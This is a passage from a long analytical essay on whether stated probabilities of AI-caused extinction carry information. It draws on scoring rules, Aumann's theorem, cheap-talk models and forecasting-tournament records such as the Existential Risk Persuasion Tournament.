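Masrani denies that a listener should reason like this when the numbers don't come from data. He considers it an argument from authority to cite either his invented expert's 0.00001% or the one in two that Ord took from real experts. He says a number that isn't constrained by real or simulated data only measures how confident the speaker feels, so anyone who rejects his expert's number must also reject the one from Ord's experts.

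But the two numbers came about in different ways. Masrani chose 0.00001% to make a point, and would have chosen it whether or not machines were about to overtake people, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his number is not evidence either way. This doesn't show that all stated probabilities are uninformative, just as painting 30°C on a strip of glass doesn't show that thermometers are unreliable. Mauricio's general answer, in his opening letter, was that credences are informative if people form them in ways that make them correlate with objective probabilities.

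Masrani is right, however, that nobody can tell a thermometer from a painted strip by reading it once. The listener has to know something about the source as well, and Masrani accepts that a record can supply this. He looks at a year of Alexander's forecasts and concludes that "we can trust Scott when he says he's confident about something". He adds that this is a fact about Alexander and not about the future, and that anyone could have discovered it by giving Alexander a few hundred questions from a pub quiz. That seems true, but people also find out whether a thermometer works by testing the thermometer. (Whether a good record on other questions makes someone reliable about human extinction is much less clear.)

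The listener must then decide whose record to trust. Masrani quotes Mauricio's suggestion that people could use data on how well different kinds of experts have predicted. Such data would count against the theologians who have kept forecasting the end of the world. Masrani replies that half of America regards Tucker Carlson as an expert and the other half Rachel Maddow, and that people collect data to support whomever they already trust. This fairly describes how people behave, but they could do better where forecasters have records, as weather forecasters do. His objection is stronger for extinction, where nobody has a record and it's easier to choose the expert one already agrees with.

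Extreme probabilities need particular care, because hardly anyone who claims to be 99.99999% sure is wrong only one time in ten million. If a listener took Masrani's expert to be as well calibrated as he claims, with a break-even point of 50%, it would take twelve independent people saying 80% to outweigh him. If people who claim such certainty are actually wrong one time in a hundred, four independent people saying 80% are enough.

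In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defends citing an expert's probability in reply to an argument. He has noticed that some people get angry when anyone mentions that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the probability of a global catastrophe from AI at 20%. They have a long argument for a much lower figure, and they object to having it answered with a number. Alexander replies that "Bengio's p(doom) is 20%" is the same type of statement as "climatologists believe global warming is real". If somebody has a clever argument that the planet isn't warming, it's reasonable to reply that climatologists disagree, so the argument has probably missed something. Alexander calls this reply a pointer to climatologists' many arguments rather than an argument about the climate itself, and says that everyone else should give weight to the fact that those arguments convince experts. Anyone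 who wants to know why Bengio says 20% can read his papers.

Alexander is right that both statements report what somebody believes, and that attaching a percentage to a belief doesn't make it less respectable. But the climatologists' belief gives a stranger good reason to believe in warming because they are numerous, almost all agree, and have taken separate measurements with weather stations, ships and satellites. Bengio is one person, and Yann LeCun, who is just as eminent, thinks doom far less likely. If Bengio's number is a sign that a body of arguments lies behind it, so is LeCun's. According to *Updating on the evidence of others*, laypeople can sometimes resolve disagreements between experts by multiplying odds, but here they would have to guess what odds each expert started with and how much evidence the two share.

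Someone who reads enough climate science will find measurements from which they can draw the same conclusion. Bengio's papers may help a reader see why he is worried, but probably not why he settled on 20% rather than 10%. He chose that number by his own judgement, so the reader has to either trust his judgement or use their own.

So Masrani's argument works when listeners can't tell whether a source is reliable. Alexander's argument works only if the source is reliable and people can inspect its reasons. When he appeals to a whole profession, its members must also have reached their views somewhat independently. The two men disagree less than they seem to, because both would rather have the arguments than a stated probability. Mauricio agreed with Masrani about this from the start. The number is mainly useful to someone who hasn't read the arguments or can't judge them.

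Somebody who has read all of Bengio's reasons shouldn't count his 20% as a further reason, since it only sums up what they have already taken into account. The figure can still help them check their reasoning. Suppose five friends divide a restaurant bill. One works out that each owes $43, and another gets $45. Both have seen the same bill, so neither has evidence that the other lacks, but the first friend should be less sure of $43 than before, because she may well be the one who made a mistake.

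### Can honest people agree to disagree?

Bengio and LeCun each know roughly what the other thinks, and they still disagree. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a theorem that rules out such disagreement under certain conditions. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

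Aumann's proof is short. If it is common knowledge between the two people that the first person's posterior is, say, 60%, then it is 60% whatever else she may have learned. The probability given only the common knowledge is an average over those cases, so it must be 60% too. The same reasoning applies to the second person's posterior. Since they started with the same prior, the probability given the common knowledge is the same for both, and so their posteriors must be equal.

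Aumann gives an example with four equally likely possibilities, which we can turn into a card game. One of the cards A, B, C and D lies face down, and there is a prize if it is A or D. Erin learns only whether the card is one of the first two or one of the last two, while Felix learns only whether it is D. Both know these rules. The card is in fact A. Erin knows that it is A or B, so she gives the prize a probability of 1/2. Felix knows that it isn't D, so he says 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, but the numbers differ. The theorem doesn't apply because Felix can't be sure that Erin knows his number. As far as Felix knows, the card could be C. Erin would then think it might be D, in which case Felix would be certain of the prize.

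Felix now says "one third", so each knows that they both know the card isn't D. Erin says her probability is still 1/2. If the card were C, it would have dropped to 0, so Felix can rule out C and moves to 1/2 as well. They now agree, though neither has said anything about the cards.

Econlib quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who conclude that another person's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". But a stated probability can leave out how much evidence the person has. In another of Aumann's examples, two people think every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each makes some private tosses. Someone who sees a single head will give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, as will someone who sees three heads and a tail. If one person now says 2/3 and the other says 1/3, neither knows how many tosses the other has made. The theorem implies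 that they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging revised probabilities, but it would be much quicker to tell each other the results of their tosses.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. Both people must have the same prior. The economist John Harsanyi defended this assumption with a version of the uniqueness thesis. Aumann admitted that his result might count as evidence against this assumption, because people who respect each other do disagree about probabilities. He replied that they may think the other has made a systematic mistake in weighing the evidence. He also pointed out that exchanging probabilities makes sense as a way to exchange information, but not if the probabilities differ because of "innate" priors. The differences in worldview behind the tournament's disagreements suggest that estimates of p(doom) often differ for this reason.

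Aumann added that people who tell each other their posteriors must trust each other. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is no use to a listener who thinks she is not saying what she believes.

### When the speaker wants something

People have many reasons to state a probability besides informing somebody. Someone who sells AI chips may want the public to stay calm, and someone who raises money for AI safety may want it to worry. Hinton means his numbers as a warning. In a group that admires high figures or low ones, a suitable p(doom) can show that the speaker belongs. A listener may learn from such numbers who is alarmed or who belongs to which group. But if the speaker would have given the same number whatever the evidence about AI, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 for extinction, so it gives the listener no reason to revise their own probability.

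Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and isn't bound by it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose an adviser knows the size of some risk, and a minister will act on what the adviser tells her. Beforehand, she thinks every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. She wants to act on the true figure, but the adviser wants her to act as if the risk were 10 percentage points higher.

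If the minister believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 points to each of them. If she subtracted 10 points to allow for this, he would add 20. She therefore can't rely on exact figures, but she can still learn something from two vague words. The adviser says "low" if the risk is below 30% and "high" if it is above. The minister then acts on the middle of the range he reports, which is 15% for "low" and 65% for "high". At a true risk of 30%, the adviser would like her to act on 40%, which is halfway between 15% and 65%, so he has no preference between the two words. He does better by saying "low" when the risk is below 30% and "high" when it is above, so he has no reason to lie.

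If the adviser wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the minister could learn nothing from him. Even if he wanted to exaggerate by a single point, he could convey at most seven grades of risk. Alexander's hundred grades are therefore of little use unless the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. When they want exactly the same thing, cheap talk can be perfectly informative, as when a husband tells his wife how likely their house is to flood. Real advisers also have reputations and consciences, which Crawford and Sobel leave out of the model, so they may convey more in practice.

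Speakers can also make a sacrifice for a belief they have stated. Few people would leave mathematics for AI safety, as Tsimerman did, over a belief they didn't hold, so his choice is good evidence that he is sincere. It is much weaker evidence that he is right about AI, because people have also given up a great deal for false beliefs.

### Making accuracy pay

Another remedy is to reward people for accuracy, but not every reward works. Suppose a forecaster is 30% confident that an event will happen. Her penalty will depend on the distance between her stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows her expected penalty if it equals this distance, and if it equals the distance squared.

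| Stated probability | Expected penalty (distance) | Expected penalty (square of distance) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the penalty is the plain distance, she does best by saying 0%, although she doesn't believe it. If it is the square, she does best by saying 30%. A way of marking forecasts is a proper scoring rule if forecasters always expect to do best by stating their real credence. The squared penalty, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the best-known example. If p is her real credence and q is the one she states, she expects a penalty of

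p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Her choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

Penalising forecasters for inaccuracy restores the connection between the number they state and what they believe, so long as they have no stronger reason to exaggerate. Small exaggerations add little to the penalty. If the penalty is £100 times the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), overstating a probability by 1 point costs a forecaster 1p on average, overstating it by 5 points costs 25p, and overstating it by 10 points costs £1. A forecaster who gains 10p elsewhere for every point of exaggeration will do best by adding 5 points. The listener can then expect a number that is slightly too high but still far more useful than two vague words.

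The scoring rule doesn't improve the belief itself, since a forecaster with a groundless 30% does best by reporting 30%. But it does give her a reason to look for evidence. The woman by the river, at 20%, expects a squared penalty of 0.16. Suppose she could read the gauge, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the reading would lower her probability to 5% and a 20% chance that it would raise it to 80%. Her expected penalty would then be only 0.07, so reading the gauge may be worth the effort. Nobody can give a forecaster of human extinction quite the same incentive, because no one would be left to pay her if extinction happened.

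## Do track records show that such numbers carry information?

Researchers have scored hundreds of thousands of forecasts about elections, wars and economies, although nobody will ever score one about human extinction. Many of the scored forecasts concerned events that could happen only once, and most of the forecasters had no formula. If their numbers had been arbitrary, other numbers would have scored just as well.

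### Four years of scored forecasts

The best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that began in 2011. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, paid teams of researchers to find better ways of forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analyses 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 of the project's volunteers made on 380 yes-or-no questions. The questions included whether North Korea would set off a nuclear bomb before a given date and whether China's economy would grow faster than a certain rate in a given quarter. The sponsors didn't pick questions to suit statistical models, though they worded each one precisely enough for somebody to judge the outcome.

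The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.189, while trained people working in teams averaged 0.136. Each year the project named its top 2% as superforecasters, and they averaged 0.093. They generally stayed ahead the following year, though they should have slipped back towards the average if they had only been lucky.

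The project also gave some volunteers, chosen at random, a short lesson on base rates, trends and common biases. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that the lesson took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in every year of the tournaments. It is hard to see how the lesson could have helped if the volunteers' probabilities had not depended on evidence.

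### What rounding loses

Friedman and colleagues tested whether the numbers contained more information than words would have. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal ranges, moved every forecast to the middle of its range and scored it again. With two ranges, 60% and 95% both become 75%, which is roughly what an analyst conveys by writing "we judge that it will happen". Three ranges correspond to low, medium and high confidence. American intelligence agencies have used scales of seven phrases, and the 2015 version has narrower ranges at the two ends. The table shows how much worse the Brier score became on the median question.

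| Forecasts rounded to | Untrained individuals | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ranges | 9.9% | 22.1% | 141.7% |
| Three ranges | 3.6% | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Seven equal ranges | 0.2% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| The seven phrases of 2015 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

So rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and it did the most harm to the best forecasters. (The averages are more dramatic than the medians. They put the superforecasters' loss with two ranges at 562%, but this probably owes a lot to questions they had almost got right. Someone who says 2% about an event that doesn't happen has a penalty of 0.0004. Rounding the 2% to 25% makes the penalty 0.0625, over 150 times as large, though few people would call 25% a terrible forecast.)

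Replacing numerical forecasts with seven well-chosen phrases loses little accuracy. Alexander claims in his essay for Astral Codex Ten that when superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than to 20%. The rounding study only partly supports this. For each forecaster, it calculated the smallest number of ranges that caused no statistically detectable loss from rounding. This was 11.3 for the average superforecaster, which makes each range about 9 percentage points wide, so 20% and 23% may well fall in the same one.

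This means that the evidence is much better for about eleven grades than for Alexander's hundred, but it doesn't show that the last digit is worthless. If the right probability is 23%, saying 20% adds only 0.0009 to an expected penalty of 0.177, or half a per cent, and it would take a great many questions to detect so small a difference. The forecasters seldom used the whole scale. About half of their forecasts were multiples of 10%, and another quarter ended in a 5.

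Sherman Kent divided his colleagues at the CIA into "mathematicians" and "poets" by how they felt about putting numbers on their judgements. Friedman and colleagues found little sign that only the mathematicians gain from precision. Once they allowed for overall accuracy, education, numeracy and style of thinking hardly predicted how finely a person could usefully divide the probability scale. Training, teamwork and the number of questions answered did predict it, though part of the last effect may be statistical, because a longer record makes small losses of accuracy easier to detect.

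Very low probabilities were the exception. When the researchers rounded ordinary forecasters' answers between 0% and 14% to the middle of that range, the median score improved slightly. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it improved by 7.5%. Ordinary forecasters who said 1% would often have done better to say 7%. Superforecasters lost accuracy from the same rounding, so they could tell small chances apart. But most estimates of extinction risk lie at this end of the scale, where ordinary forecasters' precision didn't improve their accuracy even on questions about the next few months.

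The study also can't show how well the volunteers would have done with phrases alone, because it rounded their numbers and they never forecast in words. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Precision helped about as much on the longer questions as on the shorter ones, but none of the questions extended to 2100.

### Samotsvety and "shmrobability"

Alexander builds a more general argument on records like these. Samotsvety is a team of forecasters who win contests, make money on prediction markets and advise businesses. Suppose a client asks whether Congress will impeach Joe Biden, and Samotsvety says 17%. Alexander argues that this number is special in several ways. Events the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Markets and other good forecasters would independently reach a similar number. The number rises or falls as news makes impeachment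 more or less likely. An oil trader who relied on such numbers would do better in the long run than one who picked numbers at random or always added five points to the team's.

Alexander thinks that a number with all these properties deserves to be called the chance of impeachment. He offers to call it a "shmrobability" instead if someone objects on metaphysical grounds. He gives shmrobabilities of 17% for the impeachment, 66% for people landing on Mars before 2050, and 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100, and he asks readers to treat them exactly as they would probabilities.

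This is a good reply to the strong thesis. If nothing constrained the 17%, 38% would have been just as good, and the trader who used 38% would not have lost money. The argument doesn't depend on whether the 17% is a report of a state of mind, a description of the evidence or an expression of a credence, since the trader who used 17% profits in any case.

The new word gives less support to the 20%. Samotsvety's number has its standing because of its calibration, its agreement with other forecasts, its response to news and its use to traders. Nobody has a record of calibration on extinctions, and good forecasters don't agree on 20% or any other figure. News about AI does change people's estimates, but they disagree about how much it should, and sometimes about the direction. No trader has yet made money from the figure. Alexander admits that people hold probabilities about AI less firmly than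 those about impeachment, but if these properties are what make the 17% special, using the same word for a number without them doesn't give it the same status.

Law makes a related complaint in his essay for the Cosmos Institute: people who switch to "shmrobability" give up the claim to be talking about probability but try to keep all its practical uses. He adds that superforecasters became well calibrated on questions with short deadlines and a history of similar events, where they could correct course as results came in. Questions about extinction have none of these features. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who has been highly accurate about elections and announces, without giving any evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Most people would not become more inclined to expect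 aliens, because they wouldn't expect skill at forecasting elections to extend that far.

Still, this example is extreme, and the same superforecasters did well on elections, economies and nuclear tests. Friedman and colleagues found that a question's region and topic did little to predict how precise the forecasts could usefully be. Some of the superforecasters' habits, such as starting from base rates and changing their minds in small steps, may also help with stranger questions.

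### The tournament on human extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was partly an attempt to find out whether such numbers carry information. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The Institute, which organised the tournament with Tetlock, asked them about both the next few years and 2100. If the people who did best on the short-term questions also agreed about the long-term ones, that would be some reason to trust their forecasts for 2100.

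The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, and the lowest quarter's answers were too close to zero to see on a graph. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of the 163 people who answered gave a probability of exactly zero. Months of argument had done little to bring the estimates closer together.

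By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI. Three questions were about how well AI systems would do on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). A fourth was about when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

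| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results come largely from the same rapid improvement in language models, so it's probably better to treat them as a single result that the experts considered about two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did. If the four were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would make the outcome about 65 times as likely on the experts' view, which would be a strong reason to prefer the experts. Anyone whose 0.38% relied on AI advancing slowly now has reason to reconsider it. The implications are less clear for someone who always expected capable AI and thought people would keep control of it.

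On other technology, both groups erred in the opposite direction. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. The experts' median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts did worse than the superforecasters here, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

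Both were far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them near the bottom of the tournament. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change also offers little reassurance about extinction, because it would be right every time until extinction happened.

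The Institute then compared participants' accuracy on the short questions with their beliefs about the long ones and found no significant correlation. The most accurate quarter of the participants didn't share any particular view of the risk. With only 38 results, the comparison could easily have missed a weak connection, and more questions will have answers in 2030. For now, the participants' records don't help a reader choose between 3% and 0.38%.

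### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The Institute has since set up a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts arises because each expert is unsure, and about half because the experts disagree. A newspaper that reports one expert's range of uncertainty therefore leaves out much of the variation among experts.

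The panel's experts seem to have repeated the mistake of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Forecasts with a consistent error can still be informative, just as a thermometer that always reads three degrees too low is informative to anyone who knows the error. But this correction applies to forecasts of progress, and nobody knows whether the same people's estimates of extinction risk are too low, too high or about right.

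Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of progress for much the same reason. A record of correctly predicting when AI would reach milestones is evidence that a forecaster will be right about the next one, as long as that milestone is clearly defined. Larger milestones are hard to define clearly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts gave a median probability of 80% that artificial general intelligence would exist before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. The definition required AI to outdo a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the test was whether most of the panel would agree that this had happened.

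### Could a record expose someone who exaggerates small risks?

Suppose one forecaster puts extinction from AI at 1% and another at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent record wouldn't show that the first was right, because exaggerating very small risks barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, and G does too, except that G says 1% whenever it is lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would need to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better. They conclude that nobody could detect G's exaggeration.

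However, they have Frances and George answer different questions. The footnote gives each forecaster's score a variance of about 0.1, which comes from the luck of which events happen. That luck hides a tiny difference in skill. If Frances and George answer the same questions, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out when their scores are compared.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, but it needs only a short calculation. Call George's floor g and the true probability p. When p is above g, the two give the same answer and get the same penalty. When p is below g, George's expected squared penalty is higher than Frances's by (g − p)². Averaged over all questions, his disadvantage is

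∫₀ᵍ (g − p)² dp = g³/3

With a floor of 0.01, that is about 0.0000003 per question. The footnote also has this shrinking with the cube of the floor, so there is no dispute about the size of George's disadvantage. What changes is the amount of luck that could hide it. Luck now matters mainly when an event with a probability below 1% actually happens, in which case George's penalty is lower than Frances's by about 2(g − p). The average square of the difference between their penalties is therefore about

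∫₀ᵍ p × [2(g − p)]² dp = g⁴/3

After N questions, Frances expects to lead by N × g³/3, and the standard deviation of her lead is about √(N × g⁴/3). She has a 95% chance of being ahead once her expected lead is 1.645 times the standard deviation, which gives

N = 1.645² × 3 / g² ≈ 81,000

This is slightly too low, because only about four of the very unlikely events would happen in that many questions, and the normal approximation behind the 1.645 is inaccurate for counts that small. Correcting for this brings the answer closer to 100,000, which is still ten million times smaller than a trillion.

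Most of those questions don't help compare Frances and George, because they give different answers to only one in a hundred. A contest using only events with true probabilities below 1% would need about 1,000 questions. An organiser couldn't know the true probabilities in advance, but could choose questions to which both forecasters answer 1% or less. George's overestimates might also be detectable without comparing him with Frances. If he says 1% about 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, his estimates are probably too high, because if 1% were right each time, there would be only about a 5% chance of none happening.

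Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that existing records can't show who exaggerates tiny risks. The Good Judgment Project asked only 380 questions over four years, and few forecasters answered all of them. Smaller risks require even more events to test. It would take about 30,000 unrelated events to cast the same doubt on someone who always says one in 10,000. A forecaster who passed such a test on dam failures and royal abdications would have shown skill only at predicting those events. Whether that skill extends to AI is the problem of the aliens again, and no number of questions about other subjects will solve it.

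Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates of small risks upwards. Under the logarithmic score, someone who says 0% about an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset. They say that a forecaster with a range of estimates should therefore choose one near the top. Strictly, as their footnote explains, the best choice is the average. Somebody who finds one in a million and 1% equally believable should say about 0.5%. That is also what the person's credence ought to be, by the ordinary rule for combining guesses about a chance, so the scoring rule isn't at fault. The figure may still look exaggerated, because it is half of the higher estimate and 5,000 times the lower one. A listener may be surprised that almost all of the 0.5% comes from a possibility that the speaker only half believes.

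### Paying people to predict one another

Another drawback of forecasts for 2100 is that they can't be scored until then. The 2022 tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The idea is that if everyone is trying to get close to the truth, the best way to predict the others' answers is to estimate the truth yourself. Researchers tested the method on questions such as the effects of COVID policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

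They doubt that it works for extinction. The method assumes that more effort brings a forecaster closer to the truth and that there is no easier way to guess the others' answers. With little evidence to study, effort may not help much. And now that the tournament's medians are public, forecasters can guess the others' answers more easily by starting from 3% or 0.38% and adjusting a little. titotal describes how the same thing can happen without rewards. A prominent thinker says 5% in a report, a few readers have that number in mind when somebody asks them for an estimate, and before long 5% is the moderate position. If the thinker had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead. So if the next tournament produces a narrower range of estimates, the reason may be that people have learned more about AI or that they have seen each other's estimates.

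Questions about other people's answers can also mislead readers of the results. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23%. So would someone who thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will call it rapid. The Institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out.

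### Percentages and odds

Small changes in how a question asks for a number can have enormous effects on the answer. In the Institute's survey of the public, the median probability of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when people answered in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Before answering in odds, people saw ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

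titotal explains the drop by anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain estimate to stay near whatever number a person has just seen. In one well-known experiment, people gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations after a wheel of fortune had stopped at a high number. The survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't tell us which mattered more. A better test would give one group the ten examples as percentages and another group the odds format without any examples.

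Whatever the cause, at least one set of answers must be wrong by a factor of several hundred. Even if the right figure were halfway between 2% and 1 in 30 million on a logarithmic scale, both would be wrong by a factor of nearly 800.

People rated extinction from any cause 2.5 times as likely as extinction from AI when they answered in percentages, and twice as likely when they answered in odds. The ratio changed little, even though the median estimates themselves fell by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. Two comparisons can't prove much, but they suggest that members of the public had a fairly steady idea of how the risks compared and almost no idea of how large either was.

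### Does asking for a credence create it?

The survey makes it hard to believe that members of the public already had a credence about extinction and that the question only brought it out. If the people who said 2% had already held that credence, asking for it in another form should not have reduced it to 1 in 30 million. Most of them had probably never thought about the number before, and produced one because they were asked.

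But a number that someone produces on request may still be a good one. Few people know what 17 times 24 is until somebody asks them, and the answer they work out is not arbitrary just because it is new. Many forecasts in the Good Judgment Project must have been new in the same way, since hardly any of the volunteers can have had a settled credence about China's growth in a particular quarter before they were asked. The rounding study shows that their numbers still contained information that vaguer answers would have lost.

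The difference lies in what people do after hearing the question. A volunteer who looks up China's recent growth rates will give nearly the same answer whether it must be written like "20%" or like "1 in 5". Someone with nothing to look up may base the answer on the form's wording. On this view, asking people for credences often creates them, and they carry information to the extent that evidence, rather than wording, determines them.

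This counts against the defence that a p(doom) merely expresses what the speaker believes. If a person says 2% to one questioner and 1 in 30 million to another on the same afternoon, with no news in between, they had no credence of 2% for the first answer to express. They may well have believed something vaguer, such as that extinction is unlikely and AI is one of the likelier causes. Experts could show that their credences are steadier by answering in both formats, some weeks apart, and publishing both answers.

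## Should the number also say how much evidence lies behind it?

An expert who says 10% in March and again in October may have studied the question so thoroughly that little could change her mind, or she may know almost nothing about it and have learned nothing since March. Her listeners can't tell which from the number, and Alexander argues in his Astral Codex Ten essay that they shouldn't expect to. He gives heads 50% in all three of his cases (the fair coin, the coin of unknown bias and the unspecified process), and in his view that number describes the balance between the outcomes, not his level of information.

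Ordinary words don't show how much evidence lies behind an answer either. Alexander answers "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism, and also when asked whether drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of excellent studies support the first answer, while the second rests on nobody ever having proposed the link and on how weird it would be if it were true. A philosopher who has spent his life on the existence of God and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds may both say "I'm not sure", and anyone who cares how much thought went into the answer can ask.

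That seems right about conversation. But a newspaper reader can't ask, and may not realise that there is anything to ask about.

### What one probability leaves out

The fair coin and the biased one differ when we consider more than one toss. Suppose every possible bias of the second coin is equally likely.

| | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the first toss | 50% | 50% |
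| Chance that the first two tosses are both heads | 25% | 33% |
| Chance of heads after seeing one head | 50% | 67% |
| Chance of heads after seeing three heads | 50% | 80% |
| Value of watching one toss before an even-money £10 bet | nothing | £3.33 |

The last row assumes that you may bet on either side. If you have seen the second coin land heads, you bet on heads and have a two-in-three chance of winning, so the bet is worth £3.33 on average. Watching a toss of the fair coin doesn't improve your chances, because you already know the coin is fair.

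So a person's credences, taken together, already show how far new evidence could move them, and a subjectivist can fairly claim that probability theory needs no extra quantity for this. But someone who states only the first row leaves out the others. In Alexander's third case nobody could fill in the column, because he hasn't said whether the process can happen twice. Most estimates of p(doom) are closer to this case than to either coin.

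The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability the weight of an argument. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but in his view it always adds weight. Suppose the woman by the river learns that the gauge upstream is low, and her probability of a flood falls from 20% to 5%. She then hears that a dam is releasing water, and her probability rises back to 20%, now with more evidence behind it.

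Keynes doubted that people can usually compare weights. The woman's evidence after the two reports includes everything she knew before, so it plainly weighs more. It is much harder to say whether she has more evidence about the flood than a juror has about a burglary. The phrase "weight of evidence" is also ambiguous. Peden (2018) points out that lawyers typically use it for the balance of evidence for and against guilt, which Keynes wanted to distinguish from weight.

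Joyce, who gave the accuracy argument for coherence, distinguishes the balance of the evidence, which is how decisively it favours a claim, from its weight, which is how much relevant evidence there is. He thinks the balance determines the credence, while the weight mostly affects how stable the credence is when more evidence arrives.

### Ellsberg's urns

People's choices suggest that they care about weight. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the first urn.

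No single credence fits these choices. Someone who prefers to bet on red from the first urn must be less than 50% confident of red from the second. If they also prefer to bet on black from the first urn, they must be less than 50% confident of black from the second. The two credences then add up to less than 100%, though the ball must be red or black. Ellsberg reported that many thoughtful people stood by such choices after he had explained the problem, including Savage, whose axioms forbid them.

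Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, replied that you can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. You then have exactly a 50% chance of winning from the second urn, whatever is in it, so you have no reason to pay extra for the first. This works only if you can bet on either side, which isn't possible with many uncertain prospects.

In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky gives an everyday example. He imagines that he will win $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and another $100 if a business he knows very little about goes public. His best guess for the business is 60%, which he lowers to 50% to be conservative. Both prospects then have an expected value of $50, but he thinks the estimate for the business should count for less when he decides what to do.

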